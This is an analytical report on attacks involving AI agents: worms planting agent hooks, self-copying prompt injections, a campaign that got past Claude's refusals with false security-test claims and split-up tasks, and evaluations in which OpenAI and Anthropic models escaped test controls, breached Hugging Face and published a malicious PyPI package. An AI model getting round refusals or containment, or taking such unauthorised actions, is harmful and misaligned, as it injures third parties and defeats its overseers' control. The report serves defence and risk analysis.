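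The worm steals a developer's credentials and uses them to spread through every repository the developer can change. The research group OpenSourceMalware reports that the worm writes an automatic task for the VS Code editor into up to fifty branches (parallel versions) of each repository. The task runs the worm again when somebody opens the project. An earlier campaign used this technique across more than 1,900 public repositories.

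Mini Shai-Hulud added a similar trigger for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code lets developers define "hooks", commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that the worm adds a hook that runs its script at the start of every session. The worm also changes settings outside the infected project. Tenable, another security company, found that Mini Shai-Hulud and its successor Miasma search the developer's whole home directory for coding agents' settings files.

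The program around the model runs the hook, just as VS Code runs a task. The model never has to read the command or decide whether to run it, so this isn't prompt injection, and a model that resisted every injection would offer no protection. The worm exploits the agent as it would any other program that developers trust and start several times a day.

Miasma appeared after TeamPCP released Mini Shai-Hulud's code, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* reports that the first attack used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published 32 malicious package versions on npm. These packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the workflow that built a package. Cline adopted such attestations after its own incident in February.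 They help users spot packages published with a stolen token, as happened then. But Miasma's attestations were accurate even though the packages were malicious, because the attackers had inserted their own workflow into Red Hat's repositories and used it to build the packages.

On 5 June 2026, somebody used a stolen contributor account to add Miasma to a Microsoft project called durabletask. Clubic's *73 dépôts GitHub de Microsoft piratés* reports that the attacker left the existing code alone and added five configuration files, one each for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, the AI code editor Cursor, VS Code and npm's test command. The attacker also dated the change to 2020 and marked it so that automatic checks would skip it. Dr. Web's *Miasma-Wurm* explains that the malware runs when a developer opens the project in one of the targeted editors or agents, and that copying the project to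 a computer is harmless by itself. Once running, the malware collects credentials for cloud services and more than 90 other developer tools.

The file for Cursor contained a prompt injection disguised as project setup instructions, so it depended on the model following them. The hooks and the VS Code task only required someone to open the project.

Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, describes a malicious change to durabletask, after which GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organizations. Reports often say that the Miasma worm infected all 73, but the number infected could be well below that. According to HaystackID, the public record doesn't establish whether the disabled repositories carried the code that coding agents trigger. Clubic says that the worm compromised all 73 in less than two minutes, but it then gives 105 seconds as the time GitHub's automatic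 system took to disable them. Microsoft told TechCrunch, TechRadar's source, that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated.

One of the disabled repositories contained a component that other companies' workflows loaded whenever they deployed software to Microsoft's cloud. OpenSourceMalware reports that the shutdown broke those workflows. Microsoft notified what it called a "small number" of customers who might have downloaded affected tools.

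As with Cline, an earlier clean-up seems to have missed a credential. Attackers had already published three malicious versions of the durabletask package on 19 May, and Clubic reports that the credentials stolen at that time had apparently never been revoked.

Both worms spread with stolen credentials through package registries and repositories, as earlier worms did without AI. The coding agents gave them more places to hide and more chances to run. It is hard to say how many infections the agents added, because the published counts of packages and repositories don't separate machines infected through an agent from those infected through an ordinary editor or an installation.

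### Instructions that copy themselves

These worms copy themselves with ordinary code. In principle, an injected instruction could do the same using only the agents that read it.

Suppose an attacker submits one ticket instructing the shop's support agent to include the ticket's full text in every email it sends. The agent follows the instruction when it emails a supplier about a broken lamp. The supplier's own agent reads incoming mail, so it now has the instruction in its input, even though the attacker never contacted the supplier. If that agent follows the instruction too, its emails will carry the text to the next company.

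In 2024, researchers built a worm that spread between AI email assistants and named it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. Brodt and colleagues describe how it worked. A hostile email entered an assistant's database of past messages. When the assistant later retrieved that email as background for a new message, the injected text made the model copy that text into the new message. The text also included instructions to send out private data or spam.

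For a copy to spread, the next assistant must store the message, retrieve it at the right moment, follow the instruction and reproduce it accurately enough to work again. A failure at any step ends that line of copies, and an outbreak grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. Because the outgoing message contains part of an incoming one, the Morris II paper proposes a filter that looks for this similarity. Brodt and colleagues rate the filter as easy to install but hard to maintain, since attackers can change how the copies look.

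Later demonstrations applied the idea to other kinds of agents. Prompt Infection, from October 2024, passed an instruction between agents in a single system. AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. ZombieAgent, from January 2026, combined self-copying with instructions planted in ChatGPT's long-term memory.

Researchers created all four cases, and Brodt and colleagues report no outbreak among real users. That isn't strong evidence that none has happened, because they were describing well-known cases rather than searching for outbreaks, and their list ends in January 2026. Among the cases here, Miasma comes closest to an outbreak. It carried an injected instruction, in the file for Cursor, into real repositories, but that instruction started the malware, which then made the copies using stolen credentials. Self-copying instructions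 that rely on the models themselves to spread remain unconfirmed outside research demonstrations.

### How often do attacks get this far?

Brodt and colleagues argue that multi-stage attacks have become routine. They classify 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, but their counts of how many reached four or more stages differ. They give at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, while the summary table and the individual cases in the longer table both add up to 22. The introduction's figure may cover only 2025 and January 2026, when 15 cases reached four or more stages.

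A bigger problem is that the paper calls the cases "prominent" but gives no criteria for choosing them. Elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent, because researchers name them, present them at conferences and get press coverage, while a simple injection that leaks one document may attract no attention. The list would then overstate how many stages a typical attack has.

The list of 36 cases also relies heavily on the work of a few people. Twelve cases come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, helped create three others, including Morris II, and all three are among the nine cases that reached five stages. These demonstrations show what skilled researchers can achieve, but they are little evidence of what criminals usually do. The clearest financial loss on the list, the theft of $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled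 by an AI agent called Freysa, took only three stages.

The apparent trend is also weak. No case from 2023 reached four stages, but there were only three cases that year. The share rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the final period, a small difference for groups of this size. The counts also depend on how a stage is defined. In EchoLeak, the hostile email waited in the victim's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and Brodt and colleagues count this as persistence. Many attacks that arrive by email or in a shared document can therefore reach four stages without the attacker doing anything more complicated.

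The Nx attack falls within the period and exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, but it isn't on the list. Its absence fits the paper's definition, since ordinary malware started the attack and brought in the AI tools later. A count of promptware therefore leaves out one of the period's largest attacks involving AI agents, and a company that set its priorities from the list could overlook the stolen publishing tokens that spread the malware.

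## What changes when the agent itself can find and exploit bugs?

In most of the attacks so far, a person found the flaw and the agent only helped the attacker reach it. Khan worked out the route from an issue title to Cline's publishing credentials, and Claude only ran an install command. To use the SQL flaw in the online shop's order search, an attacker also has to know or guess that it exists. Outsiders usually can't see a company's internal software, which gives the company some protection.

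An agent skilled in security work could remove that protection. The attacker would send it a goal, such as getting the customer list, and the agent would look for a flaw that let it do so. It might even find a zero-day, a flaw attackers can use before the developers have a fix.

The agent's tools matter as much as its skill. The shop's support agent can look for bugs only in its few tools and whatever they connect to. A coding agent with a shell can scan a network, write its own programs and try them out.

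The best evidence that agents can find and exploit bugs comes from attackers who ran their own agents, and from AI developers whose agents went beyond their tasks during tests. These cases show what a model can do once it is pursuing such a goal, though none of them was a hijacking.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

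Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing. They also built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the agents didn't see the larger plan. A few weeks earlier, the Nx attacker had also claimed to be running an authorized security test but got more refusals, so splitting up the work may have mattered more than the false claims.

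In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a server-side request forgery flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. An operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude then used the exploit and explored the internal network. People also decided when to use stolen credentials on other systems and which data to take. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

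Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking is also a reason to doubt the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so if the operators spent hours testing Claude's claims with other tools, Anthropic would have missed that work and underestimated the human share.

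Outsiders can't check much of this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses or file samples, that other defenders could compare with their own records. Anthropic also has conflicting interests, since misuse of Claude is embarrassing, but a story about Claude's capabilities supports the company's advice that security teams should adopt AI.

The claim that Claude "autonomously discovered vulnerabilities" is also weaker than it may sound. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Anthropic doesn't say that any of the flaws were zero-days. Finding a familiar kind of flaw on a particular server takes work, but ordinary scanners can often do it too.

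Anthropic expected the skill to grow. When it announced the case, Anthropic said that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

### The MONAI Label flaw

A year later, an attacker gave agents much more freedom. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 Amazon's threat researchers found an attacker's control server exposed to the internet without a login. They could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output, which gave them a more direct view of who did what than Anthropic had of GTG-1002. Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence, based partly on the language of the prompts and the time zone.

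The server ran Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing, the authorized hacking that companies use to test their own defences. The operator gave Cairn's agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia outside mainland China and one goal, "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a server.

Most of the roughly 48-hour campaign failed. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes how the agents spent about 16 hours on a university database that required no password. They tried several ways to run code on it, then used a flaw in a neighbouring program to map the internal network, but got no further. Elsewhere, they collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories and research papers, and spent six hours trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations,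 none of which worked.

Another target ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. In about 11 minutes, the agents mapped its functions, found one that accepts uploaded files, and used the file name to write files on the server outside the intended folder. In a later session, they used the same flaw to plant a program and got MONAI Label to start it. That gave them control of the server as root, the account with full permissions.

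The 11 minutes don't include the long failures beforehand or the later session. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* quotes Amazon's "high confidence" that the flaw was a zero-day, because Amazon found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. But path traversal is an old type of flaw, and a human tester would probably check a file name field for it early. The case is therefore better evidence that agents will patiently test software few people have examined than that they can find flaws experts have missed.

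The human operator also helped carry out the attack, in addition to setting the goal. In one session, the operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same vulnerable software, and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had used the same flaw to set up that connection.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. A copy of the alert in NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-133968. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), MONAI Label's developers released a fixed version the day before CISA's listing, more than ten weeks after the campaign.

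### How often attackers' agents succeed

Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to report seeing Cairn used in real attacks, according to Help Net Security. The other three companies' reports give a better idea of how well such agents perform.

NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels and linked them to three groups, the largest of which had run over 1,100 attack projects. About one task in ten reached its goal, and those that did took just under 23 hours on average. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a group that ran 25 Cairn operations against semiconductor, defence and civil society organizations and breached ten of them. Gambit Security reconstructed a campaign against online retailers in which an operator used Cairn and two similar frameworks to compromise at least 27 companies and steal more than 600,000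 card records.

A 10% success rate would be poor for an expert who could try only a few targets, but an attacker with agents can fail on many targets and still break into others. Most of the successes probably didn't require new bugs. In Unit 42's cases, the agents mostly used weak credentials, login bypasses, and old, known vulnerabilities.

In another campaign, an operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai ran an agent on a DeepSeek model. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that when the agent couldn't exploit a known flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, it researched flaws in other software on its own. According to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, however, the agent's own attempts at exploitation failed. Unit 42 confirmed data theft from three targets and command execution on 11 others, but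 the operator achieved these by exploiting flaws by hand. The agent was much better at choosing targets, and Unit 42 estimates that in minutes it did analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours manually.

The best hint that AI can help with subtler flaws comes from Google. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes an exploit that criminals were preparing for a mass attack. The Next Web reports that it targeted a mistake in the software's design, not a memory error or a missing input check. Conventional tools often miss design mistakes because the code runs as written, and only someone who understands the program's purpose can see that the result is wrong. If a model found this flaw, as well as helping to build the exploit, it did something harder than the agents did with MONAI Label.

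### Two incidents without an attacker

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main actor was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

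Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says that no human directed the attack and that the model exploited a zero-day. According to SC Media's summary of OWASP's quarterly incident list, the agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also accessed private repositories and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the company was still assessing the damage, says it had found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

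OpenAI says its models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. The article also reports that the models had reached other outside systems.

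In the other incident, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across setup instructions during an evaluation that named a package that didn't exist. The agent published a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python package index, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials exposed there to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

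The PyPI agent didn't need to find a bug in PyPI, because anyone can publish a package there. Its skill was recognizing that it could use this ordinary permission for its task. A list of vulnerable software would not have included this risk.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face attack was new in its operator's speed and autonomy, not in its techniques. That seems right for both incidents. The autonomy matters a great deal because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had to pick Hugging Face or the security vendor as a target, and an attacker who hijacked an equally capable agent might not have to pick targets either.

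That comparison is limited because OpenAI's models were working on a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so they had less reason to refuse than a customer's agent would. The incidents show that these models have the skill, but they provide little evidence of how easily a stranger's email could get a commercial product to use it.

### What a hijacked agent would add

An attacker who can run Cairn has good reasons not to hijack anyone's agent. They can choose a model that rarely refuses and leave it working for a day. A hijacker has to use the victim's model, which may refuse, as Claude sometimes did in the Nx attack. The hijacked agent also has to keep following the injected goal through a long search. If the shop's support agent finishes each ticket in a minute and starts the next with a clean context, it has no time to search for bugs.

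A hijacked agent's advantage is that it may already be inside the network, with its owner's permissions. The MONAI Label operator, by contrast, had to give Cairn's agents a connection into the second university, apparently by breaking into a server there. In one of GTG-1002's successful break-ins, Claude went on to map the internal network and identify valuable systems such as databases. An attacker who hijacks an agent that can do this doesn't need to know what software the company runs.

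The victim would also pay for the computing. That could matter to attackers, since Unit 42 thinks the operator in Zhuhai let the agent narrow its list of targets partly to save on computing.

The greatest risk therefore comes from agents that run for hours with a shell and network access, mostly coding agents. For these agents, David C's worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, must also include flaws that nobody has recorded yet, in any system the tools can reach. A company that checks its agent only against a list of known CVEs would underestimate the possible damage and would have to rely more on isolating the agent.

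None of these cases involved a hijacked agent that searched for bugs on its own. The operators of GTG-1002, Cairn and the DeepSeek agent ran their own agents, and no outsider steered the agents at OpenAI or Anthropic. For Cline and EchoLeak, researchers showed how outsiders could steer someone else's agent, but people had already found the flaws. The Nx malware came fairly close, because it prompted victims' AI assistants to search the victims' machines, but the search was for files containing secrets, not new vulnerabilities.

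Both halves have worked separately, so the combination is probably feasible. It is much harder to say how often it would work, because the agents that hacked best in these cases had few safeguards, and the commercial agents that attackers might hijack have more. A good test would take a commercial agent with its normal safeguards, plant text that gives it a goal but no exploit, and put unrecorded flaws within its reach. The testers would count how often the agent accepts the goal and how often it also finds a way to achieve it.

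### The same skill in defenders' hands

Anthropic says it releases models that can do this because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the GTG-1002 data, and Hugging Face says it detected and examined the July intrusion largely with AI.

Defenders also have some advantages in the search for bugs. They can give an agent the source code of their own software, let it attack a private copy without fear of detection, and fix the bugs it finds before release. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes an Amazon system in which one group of agents looks for flaws and another works out fixes. Amazon says the system can test more than 200 hacking methods in 90 minutes.

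The MONAI Label case partly supports this argument. Cairn and MONAI Label's code are both free, so a defender could have run the same search and might have found the flaw just as quickly, but apparently nobody did. Amazon can pay engineers to build such a system for its own infrastructure, whereas many open-source projects have few people to run one or check its results. False findings like Claude's would take up some of their time.

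Finding a flaw first also helps defenders only if somebody repairs it, and the AI repair tools that Ma and colleagues tested produced mostly faulty patches. Even when a patch is good, the attacker's exploit still works against users who haven't installed it.

Security companies disagree about how much defenders need to change. Unit 42 recommends better control of credentials, fewer exposed systems and regular patching, which suits the old flaws in its cases. Gambit argues that fast patching is no longer enough and that companies should prepare to restore their most important systems during an attack. Both can be right. Prompt patching stops most of the attacks Unit 42 saw, but companies could not have patched MONAI Label in September.

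Some precautions work even against a flaw nobody knows about. MONAI Label's developers now advise running the server under an account without special privileges and restricting where it can write files. The planted program gave the agents root access, apparently because MONAI Label was running as root. Under an ordinary account, the agents could still have exploited the flaw, but they would have needed a second flaw to take full control of the server.

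## How does the damage grow with the number, speed and sameness of agents?

Running MONAI Label under an ordinary account limits what an attacker can do on one server. The total damage from an attack also depends on how many agents it reaches, how fast they act and how long they continue. A simple estimate multiplies these factors together:

harmful actions = N × p × q × r × T

Suppose a vendor runs one copy of the support agent for each of 10,000 shops. A flaw in the refund tool allows refunds to any card, and an attacker sends every shop a ticket telling the agent to exploit it. The values in the table are hypothetical.

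| Input | Meaning | Value | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Agents that read the hostile text | 10,000 | The attacker, by sending more tickets, and the shops, by restricting who can open one |
| p | Chance that the text hijacks each agent | 2% | The model's developer, the vendor that chooses the model and its filters, and the attacker |
| q | Chance that a hijacked agent can reach the bug with enough authority | 50% | The vendor and the shops, through patches and permissions |
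| r | Harmful actions per agent per hour | 60 | The vendor, through limits in the tool's code |
| T | Hours until somebody stops the agents | 8 | The vendor and the shops, through monitoring and an off switch |

The ticket hijacks 200 agents, and 100 of them can reach the flaw. Those 100 issue 6,000 refunds an hour, or 48,000 in eight hours. If the vendor stops them after 15 minutes, they issue only 1,500.

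Halving any input halves the total, but the vendor has firmer control over q and r than over p. It can limit q and r in code. It can lower p by buying a more resistant model, but the attacker can raise p again by writing a better ticket.

### When copies fail together

The estimate is an average, and a single attack can turn out very differently. If the agents fail independently, so that hijacking one doesn't change the odds for the others, the number hijacked has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(N × p × (1 − p)), or 14. The vendor could expect about 200 hijacked agents and would almost never see more than 250.

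If the copies are so alike that a ticket works on either all of them or none, the average number hijacked is still 200, but the standard deviation is 1,400, because each new ticket has a 98% chance of hijacking no agents and a 2% chance of hijacking all 10,000. If it works, the agents issue 2.4 million refunds in eight hours.

Even slight sameness among agents makes the number of losses vary much more. If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ), so a correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 14 to about 141. Each shop's risk stays at 2%, but the vendor or its insurer may have to cover thousands of losses at once.

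If the agents all fail together, the average stays at 200 only when the attacker sends an untested ticket. An attacker who first practises on a copy of the agent, and sends only a ticket that works, hijacks all 10,000. A tested ticket still hijacks only about 200 if the agents fail independently.

Real copies probably fall between these extremes, because a model's answers vary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from their public contest against the same models. Many failed the second time, but at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again. A tested ticket that works half the time would hijack about 5,000 of the vendor's agents.

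### The argument over software monocultures

Security experts debated the same problem when most personal computers ran Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared the dominance of Windows to a farming monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults but don't help if one attack can reach them all. Worms such as Slammer had spread quickly because the next computer was very likely to run the same software. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or government. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the report, but it says the seven experts reached their conclusions independently.

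Bradner (2004) called such warnings "accurate but irrelevant", because buyers had hardly more than three operating systems to choose from. Schneier, one of the seven experts, also had second thoughts. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. This helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and using two systems provides little diversity. An attacker who needs only one way into a network can choose the weaker system.

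The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that examined the plan. The workshop concluded that uniformity helps against attacks on configuration mistakes, because experts can set up one configuration carefully and lock it, but makes attacks on flaws in the software itself worse. The report recommended going ahead and adding automatic random differences between copies, such as where each keeps its data in memory. An exploit written for one copy will then often crash another instead of taking it over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also defended combining uniform software with automatic random differences.

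Uniform configuration probably benefits agents too. Cline gave its issue agent a shell it didn't need, and one careful vendor is more likely to avoid that mistake than 10,000 companies configuring their own agents. Random differences between copies of a program are less likely to help, because an attack written in English in a ticket doesn't depend on where the program keeps its data. According to the workshop report, the technique doesn't handle interpreted languages, in which a program reads and runs code as text, and prompt injection is closer to that case.

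### Does one attack work on different models?

The vendor could move some shops to another company's model, but this helps only if the same ticket fails on that model. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model in their contest and ran them on 15 models. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model.

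Some attacks also worked for many different goals. One template presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios. One participant wrote all 63 successful versions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that most attacks in an earlier contest suited one model and one goal, but a significant subset needed only minimal changes to work on others.

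These results may overstate how well an ordinary attack would transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, and the models date from 2025, while newer ones resist injection better. Still, mixing models seems to help more against an attacker who has only beaten a weak model than against one skilled enough to beat the strongest.

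Agents with different models can also share a framework. Microsoft warns that one flaw in such a framework "carries systemic risk". Microsoft's own framework, Semantic Kernel, has over 27,000 stars on GitHub, though stars indicate interest and don't count installations. The hotel search flaw affected only certain setups, so Schneier's point about differing configurations applies here too. In the estimate, a framework flaw gives the agents similar values of q, even if their models give them different values of p.

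### When hijacked agents infect others

So far, N has included only agents that the attacker reaches directly. An instruction that copies itself, like the one in the Morris II experiment, could reach more agents.

Suppose each hijacked agent passes the instruction to 20 others, with a 4% chance of hijacking each one. Each hijacked agent then hijacks 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 more on average, and those hijack another 0.64. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … approaches 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so an outbreak that starts with one agent hijacks about 5 agents on average before it dies out. If the attacker's tickets hijack 200 agents directly, the total will be about 1,000.

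At 6%, each hijacked agent hijacks 1.2 others on average, so the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of new agents or somebody stops it. At this rate, an outbreak that starts with one agent still dies out about two times in three, because the first few copies happen to fail. If it starts with 200 agents, at least one line of copies will almost certainly survive the early stages.

An outbreak can keep growing only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. If each agent has 20 contacts, that threshold is a 5% chance of hijacking each contact. Near the threshold, modest precautions can have a large effect. If the chance is 6%, limiting each agent to 15 contacts would lower the average number of new hijackings per agent from 1.2 to 0.9, and an outbreak that started with one agent would reach about 10 before dying out.

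Diversity can also bring an outbreak below the threshold. Freedom to Tinker (2004) describes a "monoculture penalty" for popular products, which attract more attackers and spread infections faster because the next machine probably runs the same product. If the instruction couldn't hijack half of the 20 contacts because they used a different model, each hijacked agent would hijack an average of 0.6 others instead of 1.2. Two models would then be much better than one, despite Schneier's doubts. But if each hijacked agent hijacked ten others, the outbreak would still grow fast after that number was halved. Two models would also help less if the same instruction worked on both, as the contest results suggest it might.

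This calculation gives every agent the same number of contacts. In practice, one agent that emails thousands of customers could spread the instruction further than hundreds of agents that rarely send anything.

### Two cases compared with the estimate

The Cline and Instagram incidents show how the rate and duration of real attacks can differ.

| Case | Harmful actions | Duration | Average per hour |
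|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent (illustrative) | 48,000 refunds | 8 hours | 6,000 |
| Cline | About 4,000 downloads | About 8 hours | 500 |
| Instagram | Up to 20,225 account takeovers | About 44 days | 19 |

Neither case tests the whole formula, because the attackers didn't have to hijack an agent for each victim. The figures include the total and the duration, but not separate values for N, p, q and r. The example's hourly rate is 12 times Cline's, so it may be too high, though two cases can't show how fast a future attack could be.

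The Instagram attack was much slower than Cline's, but it lasted about 130 times as long and so affected about five times as many accounts as Cline had downloads. If the takeovers were spread evenly over time, stopping them after a week would have limited the total to about 3,200. That total would be lower if most takeovers happened later, as more people learned the method.

The Cline incident shows that detection alone doesn't end an attack. Likhith (2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the package at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after the publication time Rizwan gives. Cline published a clean version more than seven and a half hours later. If downloads were evenly spread, stopping them at the first alert would have limited the total to about 120. T therefore includes both the time to notice an attack and the time until someone with the authority to stop it does.

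### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate counts all harmful actions equally. A refund costs the shop $38, but one database query could expose every customer's address. If the first query does all the harm, lowering r or T won't help much, and the defence has to target N, p or q.

Attackers also choose their targets, as they did with the famous accounts and short usernames on Instagram. Someone attacking the shops would look for those with the most money and the loosest permissions. Averages across all 10,000 shops could therefore understate both q and the cost of each action.

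The estimate also treats r and T as independent, although a faster attack is easier to notice. Suppose the vendor's software stops all refunds after it counts 500 suspicious ones across all shops. An attacker who gets 6,000 refunds an hour reaches that limit in five minutes. An attacker who slows down to 60 an hour across all shops can continue for over eight hours but still gets only 500 refunds. The alarm works because the vendor can see every shop, while each shop can see only its own agent. The vendor can also stop or repair all its identical agents with one change. Sameness can therefore shorten an attack, even though it makes the agents more likely to fail together.

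### Slowing agents down

Schneider's workshop report also recommends slowing the spread of attacks, using automatic controls because attacks can move faster than people. For agents, the simplest of these controls is a rate limit, which lowers r. If the refund tool accepts only ten refunds an hour from each agent, the total in the example falls from 48,000 to 8,000. As with the refund cap, the tool's code has to enforce this limit. The vendor also needs an overall limit, because under a per-agent limit the total can still grow with the number of hijacked agents.

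Rate limits can block legitimate work. A product recall might bring in far more than ten valid claims an hour. An attacker could also use up the allowance with false claims, making real customers wait. A slower attack may take longer to notice, and if cutting r to a sixth made T six times as long, the damage would be the same.

A spending cap limits the total loss directly. At $38 each, the 48,000 refunds would cost about $1.8 million, and the earlier $50 limit on single refunds wouldn't block any of them. If each agent could refund at most $1,000 a day, the 100 agents that reach the flaw could lose at most $100,000 that day, however fast they worked. But somebody has to raise the cap on busy days, and a fraudster may try to persuade that person to raise it. Daily caps on how many records an agent can read work less well, because an attacker may need only one record.

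Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. If the payment software holds each refund for 12 hours and the vendor discovers the attack after eight, the vendor can cancel all the refunds before any money leaves. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem before it ends. Meta took about six weeks to discover the Instagram problem, so a one-day hold on password resets would have helped only if Meta had also warned each account's owner and the owner had responded.

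Customers can usually wait half a day for a refund, but an agent can't do its job if every search or reply takes that long. The vendor could delay only unusual refunds, such as those to a new card. Most customers wouldn't notice, but an attacker could avoid the delay by making fraudulent refunds look ordinary.

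## Which design rules limit what a hijacked agent can do?

Rate limits and delays reduce the damage after a hijacked agent starts issuing refunds. Other design rules are meant to stop it from issuing a bad refund at all. Designers who use these rules assume that some injections will succeed, as a few did even against the most resistant models in Gray Swan's tests. In the estimate for the 10,000 shops, the rules mostly lower q, the chance that a hijacked agent can reach a bug with enough authority to exploit it.

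### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

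The shop's support agent has all three, because it searches the order database, reads tickets and sends email. It can't do its job without tickets, so the shop might restrict the email tool to the customer who opened the ticket. It also has to limit the database search to that customer's own orders. Otherwise, an attacker could open a ticket asking for other people's addresses, and the agent would send them to an approved recipient.

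Willison lists more than a dozen data-theft flaws of this kind in commercial products. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that carried data out. People who connect their own tools through MCP don't get that help, and they can assemble the trifecta without noticing. A single MCP server for GitHub had all three parts. It could read public issues that anyone can write, read private repositories, and publish what it found there in a pull request.

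The trifecta concerns only data theft. It does not cover a hostile ticket that makes the agent refund $500 for a $38 lamp, because no private data leaves the shop.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broad enough to cover the refund. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the wording. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

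- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

A refund changes state, so the support agent has all three properties even without its email tool. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The shop could instead let the agent only read tickets, look up orders, and fill in a refund form. Ordinary code would then check the form and make the payment.

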